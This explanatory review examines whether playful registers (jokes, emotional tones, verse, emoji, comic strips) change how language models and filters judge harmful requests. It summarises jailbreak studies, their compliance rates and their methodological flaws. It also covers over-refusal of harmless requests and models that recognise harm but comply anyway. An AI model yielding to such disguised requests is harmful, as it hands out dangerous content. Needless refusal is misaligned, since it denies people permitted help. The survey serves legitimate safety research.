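# Whether AI models judge harm the same way when a request is playful, cartoonish or childlike

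## What register is and what counts as a harm judgment

AI systems that answer questions and draw pictures for the public have to decide whether a request is harmful. A language model, which writes text in reply to text, may refuse a request. A moderation classifier, which sorts content into allowed and disallowed, may block a message. An image generator may decline to draw a scene, or withhold the finished picture. In principle, these decisions depend on what a person asks for or what a picture shows. Researchers have begun to measure whether manner alone also changes them, by presenting the same content as a flat question, a joke, a nursery tale or a cartoon. Their results depend a good deal on how they defined "manner" and "harmful".

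### One request, four versions

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to open a padlocked garden shed without the key. The request is mildly hazardous, because the person has probably lost the key but could be a burglar. They could phrase the request in at least four ways.

| | Plain register | Playful register |
|---|---|---|
| **No fictional pretext** | Asks in one flat sentence how to open the lock | Asks the same thing with a joke, a pet name for the lock and a row of emoji |
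| **Fictional pretext** | Explains, in flat prose, that a character in a novel must open the lock, and asks how | Asks for a bedtime story in which a small animal opens the lock, and how |

A full answer would teach the person the same thing in all four cases. Moving across a row changes only the register, which is the manner of a text or image rather than what it asks for or shows. Moving down a column adds a fictional pretext, an explicit claim that the request is for a story, a role or an imagined world. An experiment that compares only the flat question with the bedtime story changes both, so if the chatbot refuses one and answers the other, we can't tell which change caused the difference.

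*Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (Islam, Lia and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on harmful requests written in several versions, including formal Bengali newspaper prose and casual Bengali chat. The models gave partly or fully harmful answers to 63.3% of the newspaper versions and 45.8% of the casual ones, and the paper attributes this gap of about 17 points to writing style. However, the newspaper versions were also framed as reporting from the ground, and the casual ones as a plea for help from a friend or a person in an emergency. Each register came with its own professional or personal pretext, whereas the pretext in the shed example is fictional, so the gap reflects register and pretext together. The study varied formality and did not test playfulness. Still, the casual versions drew fewer harmful answers than the formal ones, which counts against the assumption that a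 relaxed tone always loosens a model's refusals.

### What linguists mean by register

In *Halliday on Learning to Mean*, an extract from a 1975 book on how children acquire language, the linguist Halliday defines a register as a configuration of meanings that goes with a type of situation. Three aspects of the situation shape the register: the activity and its subject matter (the field), the relationship between the people involved (the tenor), and the channel, such as speech or writing (the mode). Biber and Conrad's definition in *Register, Genre, and Style* is easier to apply to a page of text. They describe a register by its situation of use, the words and structures common in it, and the function that links the two. For example, conversation is full of "I", "you" and questions because two people are addressing each other.

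Both definitions are too wide for studying harm judgments. Halliday's field includes subject matter, which has to stay fixed in a test of whether manner affects a decision. The sense needed is closest to tenor, which Lancaster University's teaching material explains as the way politeness and formality change with the listener and the social setting. But it is broader than Biber and Conrad's definition in another respect. They separate register from "genre", the conventional structure of a whole text, such as the way a letter opens and closes, and from "style", choices that reflect aesthetic preference and serve no particular function. By their scheme, the stock opening of a fairy tale is a matter of genre, and a few cute words may be only style. A language model receives all of it as one string of text, so "register" here covers all three, as well as the look of a picture.

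Lancaster's material also has a name, "register borrowing", for using a register outside its usual situation. The playful shed request is an example, because an adult uses nursery language to ask about padlocks outside a nursery.

Halliday's own example helps explain why register and pretext so often occur together. When a mother tells a traditional story at bedtime, the real situation is intimate and relaxed, while the imagined one involves wolves and woodcutters. Her soothing manner suits the real situation and the fiction belongs to the imagined one, but a person who imitates either will usually include the other. Halliday also counts typical characters, chains of events and patterns of dialogue among the features of the children's-story register, so for that register the line between manner and pretext is partly artificial. Tests that use a joking or childlike voice without a story separate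 the two more cleanly.

### Five kinds of playfulness

"Playful, cartoonish and childlike" runs together at least five features that a writer or illustrator can vary separately:

- humour, which may be dry and entirely adult;
- cuteness, such as pet names, diminutives, emoji and small round animals;
- simple child-level language, with short words and short sentences;
- children's-story conventions, such as stock openings, talking animals and a third attempt that succeeds;
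- cartoon drawing style, with outlines, flat colour and simplified faces.

A fire-safety leaflet for six-year-olds uses simple language but no jokes, and a cartoon can show a massacre. So a finding about one of the five does not necessarily hold for another.

Few studies directly test cute or childlike style. Most of the evidence concerns humour, verse, emotional tone and comics. *Bypassing Safety Guardrails in LLMs Using Humor* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2025) covers humour, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) covers verse and storytelling, and *Say It Differently* (2025) covers emotional tones such as fear, compassion and curiosity. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) places harmful goals inside short comic strips, so it tests the drawing and the narrative together.

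Two further studies are related to cuteness and childlikeness but test neither. *Are LLMs Safe Beyond Text* (2026) added emoji to prompts and found that a substantial fraction of the replies were only partial answers. One model, Qwen 2 7B, never gave a fully harmful answer but gave many partial ones. The paper's explanation is that emoji sequences make a request ambiguous, which would apply equally to unfriendly symbols. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) compared children's questions that gave no sign of the asker's age with questions that hinted at a child. The hints improved the replies, but the scores measured how well a reply suited a child of seven to eleven, not whether childlike language makes a model more or less willing to answer a harmful request.

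### Where a deployed system judges harm

A harm judgment is a system's decision that a request or piece of content is harmful. It may appear as a refusal, a block, a label or a rating. A commercial product usually makes several harm judgments in succession.

The most visible harm judgment is the model's own refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,200 responses from 16 models to 200 harmful requests. It sorted them by what the reply did, since a model can announce a refusal and then answer, or agree to help and then not answer. The models complied fully in 17% of cases, complied partly in 4% and refused in 77%, meaning that the reply did not do what the user asked. About one in ten of these refusals was implicit, so the reader had to infer it, for instance because the model had answered a safer question without saying so. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models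 from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, and those from early 2026 in 4% or fewer. A researcher who counted refusals by searching for "sorry" would have mistaken this change in wording for a large drop in safety.

In the remaining 2% of cases, Li and colleagues received an error indicating that a safety filter had stopped the request. Such filters are the second place where harm judgments happen. A filter of this kind is a text classifier, separate from the model, that labels the incoming message or the outgoing reply safe or unsafe. Researchers also use such classifiers to score experimental results, and a classifier in that role is called a safety grader (papers often say "judge"). Two classifiers can label the same text very differently. Islam and colleagues ran Meta's Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard on their data and measured how closely each agreed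 with their own grader, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.014 and gpt-oss-safeguard scored 0.667.

Image generators add filters that examine pictures. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document from September 2026, describes three checks. First, a language model checks the request against policy and can refuse it. A second model, which handles both text and images, then checks everything sent to the image generator, including any picture the user uploaded. The same model checks the finished image before the user sees it. A cute description could therefore affect the first check, while the drawing style of the finished image enters at the last.

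Harmless outcomes do not always involve a harm judgment, either. OpenAI tested one version of the system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. The system produced an acceptable picture in 77.0% of cases, blocked the output in 21.9%, and let a violating image through in 1.09%. It blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts but only 16.3% of those for violence and gore. If asking for a cartoon version led to fewer blocks, the block rate alone would not show whether the filters had become laxer or the pictures were milder.

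### How a model learns to refuse

Developers train models to refuse largely by example. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes the basic procedure, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect requests paired with the replies they want, then adjust the model to give each word of the desired reply a higher probability, given the request and the preceding words. Most pairs are ordinary questions with helpful answers, and some are harmful requests with refusals. Few refusals are needed. In 2023 work that the paper cites, refusals made up about 5% of the examples, and the trained model responded safely to about 95% of harmful requests. Many developers then train the model further, using human or automated ratings to reward good replies.

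This procedure doesn't include the reasons a request deserved a refusal. The model has to learn from the examples which features of a request go with refusing, and these may include surface features. The familiar result is over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, show a fine-tuned model declining to explain how to blow up a balloon.

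Kim and Kim traced part of the problem to the stock phrase used in refusals. They fine-tuned small models on the same harmful requests with different versions of the reply. In one test set of harmless questions that resembled harmful ones, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% after training on a stock refusal followed by an explanation, and 71% after training on the explanation alone. Safety declined only slightly, as compliance stayed at 2% on one set of harmful requests and rose from 2% to 6% on another. The misleading cues in this experiment were words, such as "blow up", and Kim and Kim did not vary tone. The result makes it plausible that a model could also learn to associate refusal with a grim or businesslike manner, but does not show that any model has.

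Over-refusal also increases as safety layers are added. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports how an earlier image generator handled adversarial conversations written by outside testers. With filters alone, the system avoided forbidden output 95.5% of the time and avoided wrongly refusing permitted requests 94.1% of the time. When the chat model could also refuse, the first figure rose to 97.1% and the second fell to 85.6%.

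### Counting harmful answers

Research in this area usually measures the compliance rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. Papers often call it the attack success rate. The rate depends on which answers a researcher counts as harmful. Across the whole Bengali study, 53.6% of responses were harmful if partial answers counted and 14.7% if they did not.

The measured rate of harmful answers depends even more on the number of tries. An any-of-n rate is the share of requests that a model answers harmfully under at least one of n wordings, so it can never be lower than the rate for any single wording. If each of ten wordings had an independent 10% chance of getting a harmful answer, about 65% of requests would get at least one. A researcher who compared ten playful wordings with a single plain one could therefore report a large effect of playfulness where none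 existed.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a mistake of this kind in published work, though it involved repeated samples rather than different wordings. An earlier study had reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but it used the best of 392 responses to each request for its own method and a single response for the rival. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unaltered requests to an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each on a setting that makes its replies very random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

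The fairer design uses matched pairs, in which two versions of one item differ, as nearly as possible, only in register. The two cells in the top row of the shed table are a matched pair. Researchers can report how often the harm judgment differs within a pair (the flip rate) and compare it with how often the system changes its judgment when given the same input twice (the noise floor).

### Instructional harm and depiction harm

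Whether a difference within a matched pair counts as a mistake depends on the kind of harm. Instructional harm comes from information a person could act on, such as a method for opening someone else's padlock, which works just as well when written in rhyme. Depiction harm comes from seeing or reading a portrayal, so it depends partly on style and audience. A photorealistic picture of a mutilated body may distress a viewer who wouldn't be bothered by the same event drawn with stick figures, and a picture that wouldn't bother an adult may frighten a small child. A filter that allows the stick figures and blocks the photorealistic picture may therefore be working properly.

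Both text and images can depict harm or give instructions for causing it. A written scene of torture is a depiction, and a picture can contain a legible diagram or a page of instructions. OpenAI's policies for ChatGPT Images 2.5 restrict gore and also apply a version of the company's rules on dangerous biological information to every input and output image. Whether an image is a cartoon matters under the gore rule but not under the biology rule, which depends only on whether someone could follow the instructions.

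## How playful wording changes refusals

Most studies of wording rewrite the harmful request itself, which may make it vaguer or milder as well as changing its tone. Cisneros-Velarde's humour study of April 2025 avoided this by keeping every request word for word and putting a short joking passage around it. This is close to a matched-pair test of playfulness on harmful requests, although the passage contained more than jokes.

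### Jokes around an unchanged request

The requests came from three public collections: JailbreakBench (100 requests), AdvBench (520) and HEx-PHI (300). Cisneros-Velarde sent them to four open models, which anyone can download, first plainly and then inside the joking passage. The passage had four versions, in which the user, a man, a goat or a chicken supposedly wanted the answer. Further versions kept the character but dropped the humour. The table gives compliance rates on JailbreakBench as percentages. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

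| Model | Plain request | Joking, user | Joking, man | Joking, goat | Joking, chicken | Chicken, no humour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 | 13 | 24 | 42 | 49 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 14 | 28 | 29 | 33 | 2 |
| Mixtral | 36 | 24 | 34 | 33 | 43 | 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 7 |

Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, gave harmful answers to none of the plain requests, 3% of the requests with the chicken but no jokes, and 49% of the joking requests with the chicken. The 49% is the highest result from four attempts at a joking version. The average of the four is 32%, still far above the result for plain requests. Results for joking requests with the chicken were similar on two bigger collections, at 57% on AdvBench and 52% on HEx-PHI.

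Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose only slightly, from 5% to 8%, or three more requests out of a hundred, though on HEx-PHI it rose from 6% to 14%. The two models date from the same general period and both had low rates on plain requests, yet they responded very differently to the same jokes. Any general claim about language models and humour has to allow for that difference.

The measured effect of humour on Mixtral depends on the baseline. Mixtral answered 36% of the plain requests harmfully, but only 9% when the chicken passage contained no jokes, so something in the humour-free passage made it more cautious. Adding the jokes brought the rate up to 43%, which is 34 points above the humour-free passage and 7 points above the plain request. The 7-point difference is the relevant one for whether joking gets more harmful answers out of Mixtral than asking plainly. The 34-point difference is closer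 to the effect of humour itself, because the character is the same in both passages.

Even the larger figure doesn't isolate the effect of humour, because the wording that Cisneros-Velarde removed also suggested secrecy, and models could have been responding to that instead. A prompt that kept the secrecy without the laughter would separate the two effects, but the study didn't include one.

The animals usually drew more harmful answers than the people. Across the twelve combinations of model and collection, the chicken drew more than the man in eleven, and the goat did so in eight. Distance from the user may explain this better than the cuteness of talking animals, because the man also usually drew more harmful answers than the user did, and cuteness can't explain that difference. A man is one step removed from the person typing, and a chicken could not act on the answer at all. A chicken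 that wants information is also a small piece of fiction, so changing the character changes slightly more than the register.

Adding more humour to an already playful request rarely led to more harmful answers. Cisneros-Velarde tested this in two ways, by putting an extra joke at the start of the message and by spreading a joke over several messages before the request. The extra joke produced a higher rate of harmful answers than the original passage in only 9 of 84 comparisons, and the longer exchange did so in 4 of 84. For Gemma and the chicken, the rate on JailbreakBench fell from 49% to 45% with the extra joke and to 32% with the exchange. Cisneros-Velarde suggests that too much humour distracts the model from the request.

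The grading is also a problem, because Llama 3.3 70B, one of the four models tested, judged which replies were harmful. Humour affected Llama the least, but if it graded its own replies leniently, that apparent resistance is partly a result of the grading.

### Warm tones and hostile ones

Panda and Rai's *Say It Differently* covers many more models and tones than the humour study, but none of its eleven tones is playful, and it lists the lack of humour and sarcasm as a limitation. The closest is "kind", meaning gentle and supportive. Like cute writing, a kind message is warm and unthreatening, but it need not be silly or childlike.

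In the study, Panda and Rai gave 16 models 512 harmful requests from three collections (200 from HarmBench and 156 each from MultiJail and JailbreakHub). They presented each request in plain form and in all eleven tones. They produced the tones in two ways, by inserting the unchanged request into a fixed template and by having OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrite the whole request. GPT-4.1 also graded the replies.

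On HarmBench, the three tones with the highest average compliance rates were curious (13.8%), fearful (13.2%) and kind (12.2%). Sad, polite and flattering requests came next, at between 7% and 10%, followed by desperate (4.7%) and angry (4.4%) ones. Threatening, scolding and passive-aggressive requests were all below 3%. A kind request was more than four times as likely to get a harmful answer as a threatening one (2.8%). This comparison is the study's most useful result on playfulness because both figures come from the same requests, models and grader. The difference was smaller on MultiJail (6.7% for kind requests and 3.2% for threatening ones) and on JailbreakHub (11.3% and 9.7%).

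The paper's headline result is that changing the style raised compliance by up to 57 percentage points. That figure comes from one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, which went from 7.0% on plain HarmBench requests to 64.5% on GPT-4.1's rewrites. Compliance with the rewrites averages 36.1% across all 16 models, but no single tone averages more than 13.8%. An average over eleven tones can't be higher than the highest of them, so the headline figure almost certainly counts a request as successful if any of its eleven rewrites worked. The paper doesn't state how it combined the tones, but it describes the rise as showing that "at least one linguistic style" gets past the model's refusals. Counting this way gives each styled request eleven tries and each plain request one, so the 57-point rise doesn't measure the effect of a change in tone.

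Compliance with the plain requests was also oddly high. It averaged 10.4% on HarmBench, above eight of the eleven tones, and 32.1% on JailbreakHub, where no tone exceeded 12.8%. Either most tones made the models more cautious, or the study counted plain and styled requests differently, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which. The study is therefore better evidence for a ranking of tones (warm and anxious above hostile) than for the claim that any one tone raises compliance above plain wording.

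*EmoRSS* (2026), a study of over-refusal, found that emotional wording can also make models more likely to refuse harmless requests, and it found signs of the same shift in the models' internal activity. So the same tone could in principle lead to both more harmful answers and more needless refusals. A test that uses only harmful requests would miss the needless refusals.

### Removing the tone before the model reads it

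If tone causes the harmful answers, removing it should prevent them. Panda and Rai tried this with a step they call style neutralisation, in which GPT-4.1 restates each styled request in neutral language before the tested model receives it. The table shows average compliance rates across the 16 models, in per cent, calculated from the paper's figures for each model.

| Collection | Plain request | GPT-4.1's styled rewrites | After neutralising |
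|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 10.4 | 36.1 | 11.0 |
| MultiJail | 4.9 | 28.8 | 7.6 |
| JailbreakHub | 32.1 | 48.7 | 5.7 |

In the HarmBench row, neutralising brought the rate back almost exactly to where it was for plain wording, but individual models varied. Llama 3.2 3B dropped from 64.5% to 21.0%, which is still three times its rate on plain requests, while Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 63.0% to 14.0%.

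On JailbreakHub, however, the neutralised requests drew far fewer harmful answers than requests that had never had a tone added. Removing a tone can't explain a fall below the plain rate, so GPT-4.1 must have changed something else when it rewrote them, perhaps by softening the request or leaving out part of it. The paper treats the drop after neutralising as causal evidence that style was responsible, but making the requests milder would produce the same drop. Neutralising the plain requests as well would show how much of the effect comes from the rewriting.

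The styled and neutralised requests may also have had unequal numbers of tries. If the styled rate counts a success when any of eleven versions succeeds, but the neutralised rate rests on a single restatement or on eleven nearly identical ones, the neutralised rate would be lower even if tone had no effect.

Neutralisation may still be a useful defence, because an operator who wants fewer harmful answers doesn't need to know which part of the rewriting reduced them. But the tests used only harmful requests, so they don't show how neutralisation affects harmless ones. Removing the tone could make those answers worse, since a person who asks for a funny birthday poem presumably wants the model to notice the tone.

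### Verse

Verse overlaps with the playful register in limericks and nursery rhymes, though the verse that researchers have tested is mostly neither. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, put harmful requests into poems and tried them on 25 models from nine companies. (A jailbreak is a wording that gets a model to answer something it would normally refuse, and "single-turn" means that it takes one message.)

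The team first wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian. On average, the models gave harmful answers to 62% of them, ranging from 100% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. The paper gives no prose results for the same 20 requests to compare with this figure, so we can't tell how much of the 62% is due to verse. These models might often answer the same requests in prose too.

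In the larger test, Bisconti and colleagues took 1,200 harmful requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and had the model DeepSeek-R1 turn each into a poem. Unlike the smaller test, this one compared the poems with the same requests in prose. Across 25 models, the average compliance rate rose from 8.1% for the prose to 43.1% for the verse. Three models graded the replies by majority vote, and people checked a sample. All three graders were among the models tested, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, had also written the poems.

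Averages hide most of what happened, as these compliance rates for single models show:

| Model | Prose (%) | Verse (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat v3.1 | 8.8 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.2 | 66.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.1 | 43.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1 | 9.7 |
| GPT-5 | 1.1 | 6.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3 | 0.6 |

The word "universal" in the paper's title fairly describes the direction of the effect, since 24 of the 25 models became more compliant, but not its size, which varied widely between developers. Compliance rose from about 10% to 72% for DeepSeek's models as a group, and from 2% to 5% for Anthropic's. The effect varied less by type of harm, from a rise of 45 points for requests about privacy to 25 points for sexual content.

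A later paper casts doubt on whether verse alone produced these rises. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) reports a similar comparison on one model, Qwen3-14B, using poems that DeepSeek-R1 made from the same benchmark. The model replied unsafely to 563 of 1,200 poems (47%) and to 125 of 1,197 prose versions (10%), similar to the averages Bisconti and colleagues found. The paper also prints DeepSeek-R1's rewriting instructions, which were to mask the request as well as put it into verse. Bisconti and colleagues describe style as the only thing they changed. If they used the same instructions, their 35-point rise measures the combined effect of verse and disguise.

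*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* also tested Qwen3-14B on 20 poems and 20 prose versions, and the model replied unsafely to about as many prose versions (6) as poems (7). Twenty items on one model can't overturn a result from 1,200 items on 25 models, but they do show why the 62% for hand-written poems needs a prose baseline. If prose versions of those poems drew unsafe replies about 30% of the time, as they did here, verse would account for about half of the 62%.

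We can't learn much about nursery rhymes from either paper. The poems in the adversarial poetry study rely on metaphor and imagery, which make a request harder to recognise. Nursery rhymes also have metre and rhyme, but they typically use short, concrete words and describe events directly. Bisconti and colleagues did not test metre, metaphor and narrative separately, so rhyme alone may have very little effect on refusals.

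### Newer models

The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models, many of them released in late 2025 or early 2026. Some of the same researchers worked on the poetry study, and both studies started from the same benchmark. This time the researchers rewrote the harmful requests in five literary and scholarly styles, including bureaucratic prose and stream-of-consciousness memoir. The models gave harmful answers to 3.8% of the direct requests and 55.1% of the rewritten ones. Rates for the rewritten requests ranged from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

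The low rate for direct requests is good evidence that newer models usually recognise a harmful request when it is stated openly. The high rate for the rewritten requests is weaker evidence about the effect of style, because none of the five styles is playful and each rewrite also hid the request and gave the model an analytical task, such as interpreting a text. Galisai and colleagues also told their graders to choose "unsafe" when in doubt. This probably widened the gap between the two rates, since a long, ambiguous literary interpretation could leave graders in much more doubt than a flat refusal.

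Several models appear in both this study and the poetry study, and all of them gave harmful answers to a larger share of the humanities rewrites than of the poems. The rate rose sharply for two models that had rarely answered verse harmfully, from 0.6% to 25.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 8.9% to 55.6% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The graders were not identical, so the exact gaps are not reliable. But a model that verse hardly affects can evidently still give harmful answers when a request is embedded in analytical work. This suggests that much of the effect in the newer study comes from hiding the request and from the task, and less from the manner of the wording.

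These results don't show whether jokes would still affect a 2026 model as they affected Gemma 3. Gemma 4 31B, a later model in the same family, answered 68.4% of the humanities rewrites harmfully, so its refusals clearly still depend on presentation. We would need to rerun the humour experiment to find out whether humour affects them too.

### Emoji and cute wording

Research on emoji comes closest to testing cute wording, and one study separates the playful use of emoji from their use as a disguise. In *When 😊 Turns Hostile*, Cui, Feng and colleagues (2025) rewrote the 520 AdvBench requests with emoji and sent them to seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. The share of replies that received the highest of five harmfulness scores rose from 0% on the original requests to 65.8% on the emoji versions for GPT-4o, and from 0% to 28.5% for Llama 3 8B.

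The rewriting had changed the surrounding words too, so Cui, Feng and colleagues also tested the new versions with the emoji deleted. GPT-4o scored 13.0% without the emoji, which means most of its increase depended on them. Qwen2.5-72B scored 32.5% without emoji and 39.8% with them, so most of its increase came from the rewording.

Some of the emoji stood in for hazardous words, and others were decoration that made the message look like a game or a challenge. The team removed each kind in turn on a subset of 50 requests. Removing the decoration lowered the compliance rate by 0 to 14 percentage points across the seven models, and for four of them the drop was at most 2 points, or one request. Putting the hazardous words back lowered it by 8 to 34 points. Hiding the hazardous words therefore had a larger effect than the playful decoration for most of the models, and the two had equal effects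 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Decorative emoji may have a larger effect when the hazardous words aren't disguised. With those words restored and the decoration kept, GPT-4o gave maximally harmful answers to 40% of the 50 requests, compared with 14% when all the emoji, including the decorative ones, were replaced with words. Cui, Feng and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that decoration has its own effect. But the 14% comes from the full set of 520 requests, and Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-72B showed the opposite pattern in the same comparison. GPT-4o also graded all the replies, including its own.

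The smaller emoji study described earlier, *Are LLMs Safe Beyond Text*, can't help settle this. The four models it tested gave harmful answers to between 0% and 10% of 50 emoji requests, but it didn't test plain versions of the same requests, so those rates could be higher or lower than the rates for plain wording.

Direct tests of baby talk and nursery rhyme are hard to find, and none of the studies above varied cute spelling. Researchers could easily test these styles by keeping the harmful request unchanged, as Cisneros-Velarde did, and surrounding it with pet names or nursery language instead of jokes, without any story or hint of secrecy. Until someone does, the best available evidence on cuteness is the emoji decoration result, which suggests a small effect in most models and a noticeable one in a few.

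### When the model jokes back

In the humour study, the models answered joking requests in a joking tone, so a playful request may change what a reply contains as well as whether the model gives one. When the content changes, the harm is usually depiction harm, such as a joke that demeans a group of people, and it can arise even when the request was innocent.

Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement Undermines Safety*, had six open models write punchlines for 10,000 joke set-ups. The set-ups were neutral in themselves but came from jokes that relied on stereotypes. A specialised classifier labelled 70.9% of the models' jokes toxic, and a general-purpose language model labelled 34.6% toxic. Telling the models to imitate a famous comedian raised these figures to 75.8% and 39.3%.

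The five-point rise is more informative than the share of jokes rated toxic. One measure rates about twice as many jokes toxic as the other, but both show the same rise. The shares also depend on the set-ups, which came from stereotyped jokes and so invite stereotyped endings. They therefore don't show how often an ordinary request for a joke produces a toxic one. In a related test on satire, a model rated about 82% of the original, serious headlines toxic, which suggests that its ratings partly reflected unpleasant subjects.

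Dogra and colleagues asked two models for inoffensive jokes, but this helped only modestly. For one of them, OLMo-2-13B, the share of jokes with stereotypes fell from 60.9% to 51.6%, and the share of toxic jokes fell only from 48.2% to 46.3%. They conclude that models have partly learned offensiveness as an ingredient of humour, and their other results fit that view. Automatic humour scores tended to be higher for toxic jokes. In the satire test, 20.5% of the GPT-4 headlines that human readers found funny contained a stereotype, compared with 9.1% of those they didn't find funny.

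Newer models do better on ordinary jokes. Cui, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal is Not Safety!*, tested five models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5-mini, and found mild toxicity in about 6% of the jokes the models wrote in the usual way. When the models were shown one harmful example and then asked to make a plain text funny, the rate was between 10% and 12%. These rates can't be reliably compared with the older models' 35% because the set-ups and raters differed, but the increase within the study shows that one bad example can affect the tone of what follows.

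The same study surveyed 45 stand-up comedians. Of those who used AI, 31% had had material refused on safety grounds. This suggests that professional comedians don't generally find these systems lax, though some of the material may have deserved refusal, and the survey didn't compare it with serious versions of the same scripts.

A joking reply can also be safe. Cui, Yue and colleagues tested an existing defence that makes a model deflect harmful requests with a joke instead of formally refusing. Across six models and 300 harmful requests, the share of plain refusals fell from 87% to 30%, while safe replies rose from 92% to 97%. Mild toxicity stayed around 1%.

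## Separating a playful tone from a fictional pretext

The chicken in the humour study added a small fictional element, and other studies put the whole request inside a story. The tone and the fictional pretext then change together, but some of these studies include extra conditions that help to separate the two.

A pretext alone can change whether a model refuses. *DeflectBench* (2026) describes a test in which four models were asked to write fallacious arguments, such as personal attacks and red herrings, for various stated purposes. OpenAI's model refused nearly every request that mentioned a political campaign, but refused far less often when the purpose was coaching. The claim under discussion made little difference. The purpose also affected what the models wrote, as 89% to 99% of the answers written for coaching labelled the fallacy as such. These purposes were realistic, but a fictional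 story could have a similar effect by giving a request a more acceptable reason.

### Harmful goals in comic strips

Tan, Hu and Lee built ComicJailbreak, a set of 1,167 three-panel comics, for *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models*. The comics carry 200 harmful goals and 100 harmless ones on similar topics. The five kinds of comic lead to an article, computer code, a set of instructions, a social media post or a speech, and each goal appears in every kind that suits it. The team asked 20 models that accept images, six of them commercial, to continue the stories, and also sent them the same goals as plain text.

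By the study's main measure, GPT-5's compliance rate rose from 4.5% on plain text to 31.5% on comics, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rose from 29.0% to 90.5%. However, both comic figures are any-of-n rates across all the comics for a goal, whereas each plain request had only one try. The rates for single kinds of comic are much lower, as this table of percentages shows:

| Model | Plain text | Single kind of comic, lowest to highest | Any kind of comic |
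|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.5 | 2.0 to 19.0 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 8.5 | 1.5 to 12.0 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.5 | 2.5 to 26.0 | 39.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 29.0 | 17.5 to 78.5 | 90.5 |

GPT-5 mini's any-of-n rate is more than double its plain-text rate, but four of the five kinds of comic drew fewer harmful answers than plain text did, so extra tries could explain the whole rise. Extra tries can't explain the rise for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, because the social media comics alone drew harmful answers to 78.5% of the goals. GPT-5 falls between the two, with a rate on the instruction comics that was about four times its plain-text rate but still only 19.0%.

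The code comics produced the lowest rate for three of these four models. This may be weak evidence about the effect of code, because only 87 of the 1,167 comics use it and the rates appear to be shares of all 200 harmful goals.

Putting a request in a picture didn't have the same effect alone. When Tan, Hu and Lee printed the goals on unrelated meme images, Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 8.0% to 10.5% of them harmfully and GPT-5 answered 2.0% to 2.5%. Both models gave fewer harmful answers to the memes than to plain text.

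### Story or drawing

To separate the effect of the story from that of the drawings, Tan, Hu and Lee gave three smaller open models the same stories as text. They also sent the reworded goals without a story, which is a fairer baseline than the plain requests because each goal again gets several wordings and several tries. The last three columns below are any-of-n rates, in per cent.

| Model | One plain request | Reworded, no story | Text story | Comic |
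|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.5 | 43.0 | 96.0 | 89.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 23.0 | 39.0 | 65.5 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 5.0 | 14.5 | 87.5 | 90.0 |

For Gemma 3 12B, the result is about 70 points higher with the comics than with one plain request. Rewording and extra tries account for 23.5 of those points, or about a third. The tests did not measure this effect for GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so we don't know how much of their headline figures it explains.

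Even against the fairer baseline, the stories had a large effect. For Gemma and Qwen, the text stories drew harmful answers roughly as often as the comics or more often, so the drawings added little or nothing. For Llama, the text stories accounted for a little over half of the rise in harmful answers, and most of the rest came from the social media and speech comics. The social media comics drew harmful answers to 68.0% of the goals, compared with 20.0% for the same story in text and 16.5% with no story.

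Tan, Hu and Lee conclude that the narrative matters more than the image, and that drawings strengthen the effect in some models. The figures support this, but the stories come with an instruction to take on a role and complete an unfinished piece of work, and that instruction may matter more than the plot. When the team removed either of the first two panels, the any-of-n rate changed by at most six points for any of the three models. They suggest that the goal and the request for completion account for most of the effect. The study doesn't include a test with an unfinished document and no characters, which would show whether the effect depends on a story at all.

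Gemma's replies to the text stories suggest that it often recognised the harm. Many included a disclaimer, sometimes announced near the start, but still gave the harmful content. In one case, a small Qwen model reasoned that a request was harmful, wrote some of the content in its reasoning and planned to make it clearly a joke. This was one of a few examples that the researchers read by hand, so it doesn't show how often models justify harmful answers this way.

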